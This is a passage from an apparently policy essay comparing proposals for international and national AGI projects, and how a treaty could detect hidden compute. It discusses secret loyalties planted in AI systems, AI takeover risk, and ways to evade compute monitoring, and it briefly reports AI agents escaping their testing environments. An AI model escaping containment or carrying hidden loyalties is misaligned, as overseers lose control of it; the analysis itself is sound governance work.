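Here *K* is the secret key, and the project chooses the other coefficients at random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out *K*, while five founders learn nothing about it, because a curve through their five points exists for every possible key. (Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic with a finite set of numbers.)

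This protects the weights in storage, but the project has to unlock them to use the model. Unless the chips could keep the weights secret, an American government that seized a working data centre might also get a usable copy of them. The main defence would then be the kill switches, which somebody would have to use in time.

### Who would win the votes

In Forethought's plan, votes depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, including companies, which would receive profits but no votes.

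Most decisions need a simple majority, and the other shareholders together have only 48%, so the United States could make these decisions alone. MacAskill chose these numbers to make the plan acceptable to the United States and to allow quick decisions.

Major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on its goals, when to release a model and whether to amend the treaty, need two thirds of the votes. In the main proposal, two thirds of the founders must also agree. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

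Without the founders' condition, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach a two-thirds majority if all the equity carried votes. The other eight founders have 15 points, which would barely be enough if all eight agreed. But the United States could also ignore them and seek support from countries that had bought shares.

The United States might not need any support. If companies bought the whole 23%, nobody could vote with those shares. The United States could then reach two thirds alone if the shares no longer counted towards the total, but neither the proposal nor the treaty settles whether they would count.

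| How the votes are counted | US share of the total | Can the US pass a major decision alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the 23%, and all equity votes | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Companies buy the 23%, which stays in the total | 52/100 = 52% | No: it needs 14.7 of the other 25 voting points |
| Companies buy the 23%, which drops out of the total | 52/77 = about 67.5% | Yes |
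| As above, and the 10% for countries in good standing also drops out | 52/67 = about 77.6% | Yes |

If *x* points of equity carry no votes, the United States has two thirds of the votes alone when 52/(100 − *x*) is at least two thirds, which happens once *x* reaches 22. Companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points on sale. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so non-members in good standing may have no votes. In that case, their 10 points would count toward the 22, and companies would need to buy only 12.

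An American government with two thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty and abandon the intended rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. MacAskill plainly does not want this, and he could prevent it by restoring the founders' condition to the treaty. Keeping non-voting shares in the total would also help, but the United States could still reach two thirds by gathering 14.7 points from buyers.

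Some important decisions might never need a two-thirds vote. The draft lets the project change the 10^27 FLOP limit as AI improves and does not list this as a major decision, so the United States could apparently tighten the limit on everyone else by itself.

Countries outside the founding group would have very little say. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, but if every country were in good standing, its part of the reserved equity would come to only about 0.9%. It would also have no seat on the board, because seats go to countries that made more than 1% of the investment, and India would have received its shares without investing. The nine founders, with less than a tenth of the world's people, would hold two thirds of the equity.

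### MacAskill's doubts, and why he goes ahead

MacAskill acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative of most of the world's people and unjust to them. He accepts this because he thinks the United States would refuse to have less influence, and that the alternative is probably that it decides everything. He also worries that bureaucracy could let rivals catch up or cause mistakes that lead to an AI takeover. His other main doubts are that nobody has governed a technology this way before, and that centralizing development could concentrate power more than leaving it to well-regulated private companies would.

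He has also become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If both were true, the world would have less need for a monopoly, but its dangers would remain.

He still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. A monopoly could reduce racing and give its developers time to deal with misalignment. He prefers a coalition to a project run by the United States alone because each country would demand protection against the others. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but he thinks it is less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council. He also wants a good design ready in advance, in case a shock makes politicians eager to create a project.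 This last reason is convincing even for people who oppose the plan, because a treaty written in a few weeks of panic would probably contain worse mistakes than an uncertain voting rule.

MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want it than a leader chosen at random. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 5% chance of wanting it. If each leader had one vote, the chance that at least five wanted it would be about one in 30,000. But in ordinary votes the American leader decides alone, so the chance is one in 20. Real leaders are not independent, because the same political movements can spread through several countries, so the true advantage of a group would be smaller. The argument still supports only those decisions on which other founders can stop the United States, so it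 matters that the draft treaty omits their condition.

The partners would have other ways to apply pressure, at least at first. Before joining, they could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to build their own AGI. MacAskill thinks such threats would become more plausible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was close. But the United States would also have more reason to go ahead alone then. And the threats would lose their force once its AI could help it replace what the partners supplied.

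### Projects without a monopoly

Many people who ask for a "CERN for AI" do not want to stop anyone else from building AI. A reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* cites a count by the Simon Institute, which found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects with that label. Their aims ranged from testing models for safety to securing computing power for Europe. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, by the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026), uses the label for an appeal to scientists to organise a common response to AI.

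Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) worked out a European version in *Building CERN for AI*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The founding members would be EU countries and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The project would try to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, and other developers could carry on as before. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same group by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years and recommended pursuing several lines of research at once.

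Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the board. Each country's investment would partly determine its votes, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The board would set strategy and could dismiss the executive director, but it would stay out of daily work. The directors of individual research programmes would have considerable freedom, as they do at ARPA, the American agency that funds risky research. Before approving a programme, the project would give outside experts three months to help improve the plan and recommend whether to go ahead. An independent board would audit the most important work and publish parts of its findings. Petropoulos and colleagues write that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a programme.

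They also want the project to decide in advance how its rules should change. For example, if its AI became much more dangerous, the project might require security clearances or centralize control. This is sensible, because people make poor rules in a crisis. But an open project could then come to resemble MAGIC just when outside criticism would be most valuable.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that cannot afford to stay at the frontier alone. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They want many small experiments and a few different large projects. They think a partnership among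 these countries would be useful even if it never led the field, because it would train researchers and make its members less dependent on foreign companies.

Such a project might not be able to keep up. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the largest training run of 2028 would cost about $6.6 billion, though they warned that the method behind the figure was unreliable. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. A group of mid-sized countries could pay $6.6 billion, but probably not $1 trillion. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that countries that want real independence have to compete at the frontier, and admits that they are badly prepared to do so. He points out that even xAI, a company close to the frontier, now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic.

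*A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* presents this as a dilemma. A new laboratory is politically realistic but would spend its time catching up and do little for safety. Pausing development and merging all the leading companies would do much more, but their chief executives would never agree. The essay recommends international red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will. The case for the laboratory is stronger if the main shortage is research. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants a CERN for AI that would bring the leading efforts together. He thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and states.

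### Proposals from 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body, led by the United States and with China as a member, that would coordinate AI safety standards and oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI would presumably keep building its own models, so the proposal would restrict companies much less than either monopoly would.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a joint project as a way to end a ban. States would first agree to limit advanced AI, and might relax the limits once a single project could continue under their supervision. This would postpone the monopoly until its members had some experience working together. But the paper notes that the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, would reduce the risks only indirectly, and could become powerful relative to any one member.

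In *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which rivals can presumably destroy one another's AI hardware if the deal breaks down. This is still a designed endgame, because it sets the pace in advance, but it doesn't choose who develops superintelligence. No project would have a monopoly, and outsiders could examine the research while there was still time to change course.

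### Scores for four designs

The table compares four of these designs, again leaving out legibility.

| Question | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI (European version) | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain is its blueprint? | Middling: research stops if safety proofs fail, but nothing would make members drop the monopoly | Middling: the treaty is temporary and its limits can change, but the aim of building superintelligence is fixed | Low for each programme, middling for the institution | Middling: the delay is fixed, but many developers can try different methods |
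| Who can stop it? | Middling at best: members could probably leave, but have no stated power over its leaders | Middling at first, high if the US can pass major decisions alone or the project's lead becomes decisive | Low: members can dismiss its director or stop paying | Middling: a major power could end the deal, but most countries could not |
| Whose knowledge and consent does it bypass? | Middling for members, high for developers it shuts out | Middling for members, high for most of the world's people | Low: nobody outside has to join or stop | Middling: the research is public, but everyone must accept the delay |

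Intelsat for AGI does better than the dominant project in the previous section because it begins with a treaty, several governments and some physical means of resistance. In Scott's terms, its members could play part of the role that an organised society plays in a democracy, because they could say no and the planners would not control them. The voting rules give them less power to refuse than you would expect from their number. MAGIC might give its members more, but nobody can tell until someone writes its rules.

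Both monopolies also expose everyone to one institution's mistakes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on sharing power over AI, cites Scott on the danger that too much centralization creates a brittle single point of failure, or a crisis of legitimacy when the central authority makes a mistake. A defender of MAGIC can reply that competing developers are also points of failure, and that one laboratory is easier to watch than ten.

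The European CERN for AI scores best mainly because it attempts much less. It would not stop any dangerous project, and it would add one more developer. In the earlier example of ten developers, an eleventh with the same 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would raise the total risk from about 40% to about 43%. If it found safer methods and all eleven adopted them, cutting each one's chance to 4%, the total would fall to about 36%. The case for the project therefore depends on whether companies in a hurry would use its discoveries.

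## Testing national and allied projects

Treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that believes AGI is close may prefer to run a project alone or with a few trusted allies. Three well-known proposals for such projects appeared in 2024, but as of December 2026 no government has publicly adopted any of them.

### Three proposals from 2024

In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he could not imagine it leaving superintelligence to start-ups. He thought the laboratories and the big cloud companies would probably enter a joint venture with the government, much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon. He did not expect soldiers to seize the laboratories. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site,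 Congress would pay for chips and power, and close allies would join.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the best hardware from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even hostile governments would eventually be better off accepting this offer than competing. He did not ask governments to own the laboratories, so companies such as Anthropic could build the AI.

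The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November. It wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would fill those orders before other customers'. The recommendation does not specify who would control any resulting AGI.

None of these plans requires outright nationalization, because a government can direct a company's work through contracts and security rules while shareholders keep their shares. When applying Scott's questions, control of the company's work matters more than ownership.

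### Where policy stands in late 2026

The American programme that sounds most like a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data, and to double American research productivity within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The average of roughly $18 million a project is a tiny fraction of what forecasters expect the largest training runs to cost. The mission applies AI to science, but does not merge the leading laboratories or stop anyone from competing with them.

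In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The name is misleading, because he had just ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the force does not build anything. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority or budget. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk had signed a one-page safety accord with the White House, but it carries no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. At its first meeting the force commissioned a report on AI risk and did not discuss new laws, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

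Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders, defended this approach in an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He warned against assuming that today's knowledge is enough to write fixed rules, which might have unintended consequences. Much of this resembles James Scott's argument. But Kupor also said that everyone in the administration agreed "we need to win", and *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government's website, describes a race that America intends to win. The administration is willing to revise its methods but treats the decision to race as settled.

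Oversight has tightened since then. The force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Commerce Department has also reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi calls these reviews voluntary, while Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Both may be right, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill can find a voluntary review hard to refuse.

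The government may also become a shareholder. Trump said in June that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which would bring in money but very little control. Among America's allies, the European Union has moved towards shared rules rather than a shared laboratory, and in May it ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

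### The case for a government project

The most practical argument for a government project is security. Aschenbrenner doubted that a company's guards and engineers could stop a large country's intelligence service, though they may be able to stop criminals. A government can vet staff, run classified networks and catch foreign spies. Security matters a great deal if a model's weights are the most valuable thing a country owns, because a thief would not have to follow the project's safety rules.

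Supporters also want a longer lead, so that the project can slow down when its systems become dangerous. If three equal American companies merge and pool their chips, the merged project has three times the compute that each had alone. If everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold advantage amounts to a lead of log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.8 years, or about nine and a half months. That might be enough for some important safety work. But the merger gives this advantage only once, and the project has to be willing to use it to slow down.

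The argument from democratic authority favors a government AGI project over a private one because voters can at least remove a government. Forethought's note on AGI and world government points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, or ignore it once the AGI obeyed him. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders. From the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs.

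A weak state can endanger freedom too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society stay roughly in balance. AGI could make the state despotic by letting it watch and control everyone. It could also make private groups so capable that the state loses its authority. Nationalization protects against that loss of authority but increases the danger of despotism.

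A government that owns a powerful system may not be able to use it well. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried a machine-learning system for finding fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the system had flagged did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

### The case against

Other countries would probably react to a national or allied project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state starting a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be wrong to assume that rivals would do nothing while it gained permanent dominance over them or lost control of its AI. They expect rivals to spy on the project first, then secretly sabotage its training runs, and if necessary attack its data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI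 malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The standoff depends on rivals being able to tell how close the project is to success, which may be difficult if the decisive progress is in software.

Forethought's note adds that a country left out of the first AGI project might steal the project's weights or cut corners on safety to catch up. In the example above, suppose the merger frightens a rival into growing its compute sixfold a year while the merged project continues at fourfold. The rival would erase the threefold advantage in under three years, and both sides would be racing faster than before. Amodei's coalition could provoke the same response even if companies stayed private, because it openly seeks military superiority. The physicist Max Tegmark objected to the coalition on different grounds in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that winning such a race is worthless if the winner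 cannot control what it has built.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the one with China. It would improve security but also create a single target worth a much larger attack. The paper tentatively concludes that merging would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several companies can expose one another's failures, and customers or officials who distrust one can go to another.

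This does not necessarily contradict Forethought's later note, which favors a government project over a private one. The note covers only a world in which the first AGI project becomes a world government, and does not claim that a government project is best overall. Forethought favors one partly because it expects the government to take over a successful private project anyway, in haste and without allies. That possibility gives even people who oppose nationalization a reason to design safeguards for it.

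Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees no need for government control of AI. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every big communications technology has prompted calls for central management, always with the same justifications. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but radio and the internet could not command an army, so their history cannot show that AI is safe to leave alone.

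Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns mainly about an army of obedient machines. Seizing power illegally has always required help from many people, some of whom refuse. Suppose a coup needs ten groups of soldiers and officials, and each independently has a 50% chance of going along. All ten will do so about once in a thousand attempts. If AI replaces eight of the groups, the chance that the remaining two both go along is 25%. The chance rises so much because each group that might have refused was a separate obstacle, though the figures are invented and real loyalties are not independent.

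Davidson and his co-authors worry about three things in particular. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law. An insider could give them a secret loyalty, which later copies might inherit. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that are very good at strategy, persuasion or hacking. A single project makes the third more likely because it concentrates access to the strongest systems. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

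Allies could help here, because each has reason to stop another's leader from taking control. Forethought's note favors a coalition of democracies over a project open to every country. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. This difference supports a coalition of democracies, though 31% is still a lot of people.

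The note also measures representation in factors of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is only about one. It concludes that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including everybody. That is reasonable if the aim is to represent many moral views, but it is a poor answer to the billions of people outside the coalition, who may want to protect their own interests and not just add variety.

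### Who could check a secret project

Scott thought high-modernist planners could produce useful reforms where they had to bargain with organised citizens. American officials who want to shape AI now have to deal with many people who can say no. Microsoft and Amazon refused to sign the accord. Andrew Ferguson, another of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Congress is considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report commissioned by California's governor that recommends letting the state order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to build better AI. Kupor and other officials also count on outside audits and reports to company boards, because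 hiding problems could break securities law.

Several of these checks work only on private companies. A federal project would have no shareholders to protect from misleading statements. The Federal Trade Commission polices businesses, not other parts of the government, and under the US Constitution a state generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's permission. A federal takeover meant to put AI under democratic control would therefore remove some existing controls on it.

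The courts could still check a government takeover of an AI laboratory, but they would be less likely to hear a challenge if the owners had secretly agreed to it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did so openly, the owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills. Owners who had agreed to a secret arrangement would have no reason to sue. Other people would struggle to show that the project had harmed them, and the government could ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

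Congress could cut off funding, and its committees could demand classified briefings. But a member who learned something alarming in a briefing could not freely tell voters. Firms could refuse contracts and researchers could resign, but both have more influence before they hand over the weights. Hashim and colleagues warn that the executive branch can move very fast, as it did when it targeted Anthropic earlier in 2026.

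Journalists and voters would probably know that the project existed, because nobody can easily hide data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The project's leaders could much more easily hide what they had told the AI to do. Scott's kind of bargaining could survive only if outsiders were able to see those instructions and object to them. The law could, for example, require the project to show the instructions to auditors chosen by both parties in Congress, and could also protect staff who report illegal orders.

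### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows how well a secret government programme can do when its goal is clear. Its leaders funded several ways of enriching uranium at once instead of committing to one. When tests in 1944 showed that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised around another. They also used practical knowledge. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont built the first large plutonium reactor with room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for. Soon after the reactor started, an unexpected by-product stopped the reaction, and the extra tubes let operators add enough fuel to overcome the problem.

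Outside checks on the Manhattan Project were very weak. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then a few congressional leaders had agreed to keep funding the project without telling their colleagues. In July 1945 seventy scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms, but it never reached him.

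The alliance did not last either. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone without each other's consent. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement when Congress passed a law in 1946 that stopped most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. Allies who join an AGI project through a private understanding with a president would run the same risk.

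A bomb is also much simpler to plan for than AGI. The Manhattan Project had a definite end, since the July 1945 test in New Mexico showed that the design worked, and only a few people would ever operate the weapons. After the engineers of an AGI had succeeded, its owners would still have to decide what it should do in hospitals, courts and offices. Those decisions depend on the knowledge and consent of people whom researchers in a secret laboratory never meet.

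The postwar years are a better guide to that part of the problem. Many of the project's scientists feared that the army would keep control of atomic energy, and they lobbied Congress until it created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. The kind of bargaining Scott describes produced this reform, but only after the project had become public. The new commission kept the government's monopoly and most of its secrecy for years. It also later forecast nuclear power's share of electricity very inaccurately, although it had inherited a project that built its bomb in three years. The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb partly copied from the American design.

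### How the plans score

The table gives scores for four cases: a secret American project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected, Amodei's coalition, the Manhattan Project, and current American policy. As before, it omits legibility.

| Question | Secret US project | Coalition of democracies | Manhattan Project | US policy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain is its blueprint? | Middling: engineers can change methods, but the aim of getting there first is fixed | Middling: members can adjust their terms, but not the aim of staying ahead | Middling: several methods at once, one aim | Middling: officials avoid fixed rules but treat the race as settled |
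| Who can stop it? | Middling at first, high once its AI can replace people who might refuse orders | Middling: voters and members can withdraw, outsiders cannot | High: a handful of officials | Low: courts, Congress and voters can all reverse it |
| Whose knowledge and consent does it bypass? | High: foreigners have no say, and most Americans would not know enough to object | Middling for members, high for countries that must join or fall behind | High for the public, low for its own engineers' knowledge | Middling: officials consult companies and civic groups, but the public has little say in what companies build |

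The second score starts at middling because the secret project's leaders, unlike a company's staff, would still answer to an elected president. But an election checks a president only if the president needs other people's cooperation to stay in power, and a project whose AI obeys the president alone would weaken that need. The score therefore depends more on whether anyone outside the president's circle can refuse its orders than on whether a government runs the project.

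The current policy scores best on who can stop it, but a voluntary accord without penalties may do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

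## Checking what a plan must see: finding rival projects worldwide

A plan that forbids rival AI projects must have a way to find them. A secret project needs chips, a building, electricity, time to train its model, good algorithms and skilled people, and inspectors can look for any of these. Chips and buildings are the easiest to find, but as training becomes more efficient, a project needs fewer of them and inspectors have to rely more on watching people.

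*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, describes such a search in detail. It aims for a halt, but an AI monopoly would have to look for the same kinds of projects.

### Chips and data centres

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at the factory and follow them to registered data centres. Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before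 moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

Chips sold before the treaty are harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smugglers have moved some of the missing chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but a ban depends on the absolute amount hidden. At the speed the drafters assume, 100,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

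Hiding that many chips in one place would be difficult. At 700 watts each, they would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, so the site would need large power lines, and infrared cameras on satellites could detect its heat. An evader might use a site that already consumes a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so the drafters suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other data-centre equipment could reveal undeclared customers. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could entirely rule out a hidden facility of this size.

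Small clusters leave far fewer signs. The table gives the drafters' estimates for clusters of different sizes, with their schedule for registering them.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Use of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Little or none |
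| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little or none |

The drafters rely mainly on sales records, informers and surveillance of the black market to find the smaller clusters. Inspectors could also make up to 20 surprise visits a year in each country, which would have to let them in within 24 hours. But each visit would need the consent of an executive council whose only members at first are the United States and China. Either could veto a visit to its own territory, so the inspections would be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat. The drafters expect both to use their own spies as well, and the treaty permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

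### Training runs

Inspectors who find a data centre still don't know what its chips are doing. The largest known one, in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the speed the drafters assume, it could pass 10^24 FLOP in about eleven minutes, so occasional visits would not be enough.

Owners could still run existing models under the draft agreement, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. Chips training a model together have to exchange much more data than chips running one, so slow cables between them could make training impractical while leaving ordinary use possible. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or repeat a declared computation to check whether the owner described it truthfully.

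For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show the officials its code and data and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site, and each would have to approve the run in writing. A French university that wanted to train a modest model on sixteen H100s for a couple of weeks would therefore need permission from two foreign governments.

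Monitoring devices built into the chips could replace some of these visits. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the devices best suited to checking compliance with a treaty still need research, and that those available now are of limited use for this purpose. Until better ones exist, the drafters would keep inspectors on site or have owners switch their chips off.

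A developer could also evade the limits by spreading one training run over many small clusters connected by the internet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later paper by one of the treaty's drafters, considers whether governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, make smaller clusters register, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. The last two would go well beyond counting chips, because they could involve the communications of people who have nothing to do with AI. Tracking chips from owner to owner and encouraging whistleblowers would be less intrusive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that both could still work against training spread out in this way.

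### How quickly small clusters become a problem

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. If the amount falls by a factor *k* each year, a run that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need this much after *t* years:

10^27 / *k*^*t*

Estimates of *k* vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in early 2026, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of roughly 3 to 4, and MIRI's drafters assumed 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. These estimates are for the cost of training a model, not the price of using it.

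If *k* is 10, then after three years a developer could repeat the 10^27 FLOP run with 10^24 FLOP, which would not break the draft treaty's main limit. After five years, the run would take 10^22 FLOP, and the developer would not have to report it.

The same formula shows when small clusters start to matter. At the speed the drafters assume, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations in a year, or one part in 32,000 of the original run. A cluster of *n* H100s can therefore complete an equivalent run within a year once:

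*t* = log(32,000 / *n*) / log *k*

| Cluster | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 5 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 H100s | 11 years | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 H100 | 15 years | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, clusters too small for satellites to find reliably would start to matter in about a year and a half, and clusters exempt from registration in a little over three years. These clusters would also get cheaper, since Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. At that rate, the computing power of sixteen H100s would cost about $135,000 after 3.3 years, down from $500,000.

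These dates are rough. Nobody knows whether a 10^27 FLOP model would be dangerous, and a small cluster might not have enough memory to train a large model. *k* might also fall if governments limited the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that save more computation as runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that is typical, developers confined to small runs would improve more slowly. A cap that reduced *k* from 10 to 2 would keep sixteen-chip clusters from mattering for eleven years. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the results may not hold for runs a million times larger.

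Epoch AI thinks better data explains a lot of the progress too. One technique is to train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the computation. Under a halt, developers would have no new large models to learn from, but a monopoly would keep making them. If it sold access, as Intelsat for AGI would, outsiders could try to train their own models on its models' answers.

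### Models that are already public

A project can download an open-weight model instead of training its own. In the first months of 2026, the best such models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the true gaps are larger.

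If a company released a closed model with a dangerous ability, governments might have only a few months before anybody could download something similar. Inspectors would then have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which is much harder. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top public models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A cluster small enough to escape registration under the draft treaty could therefore hold one of these models.

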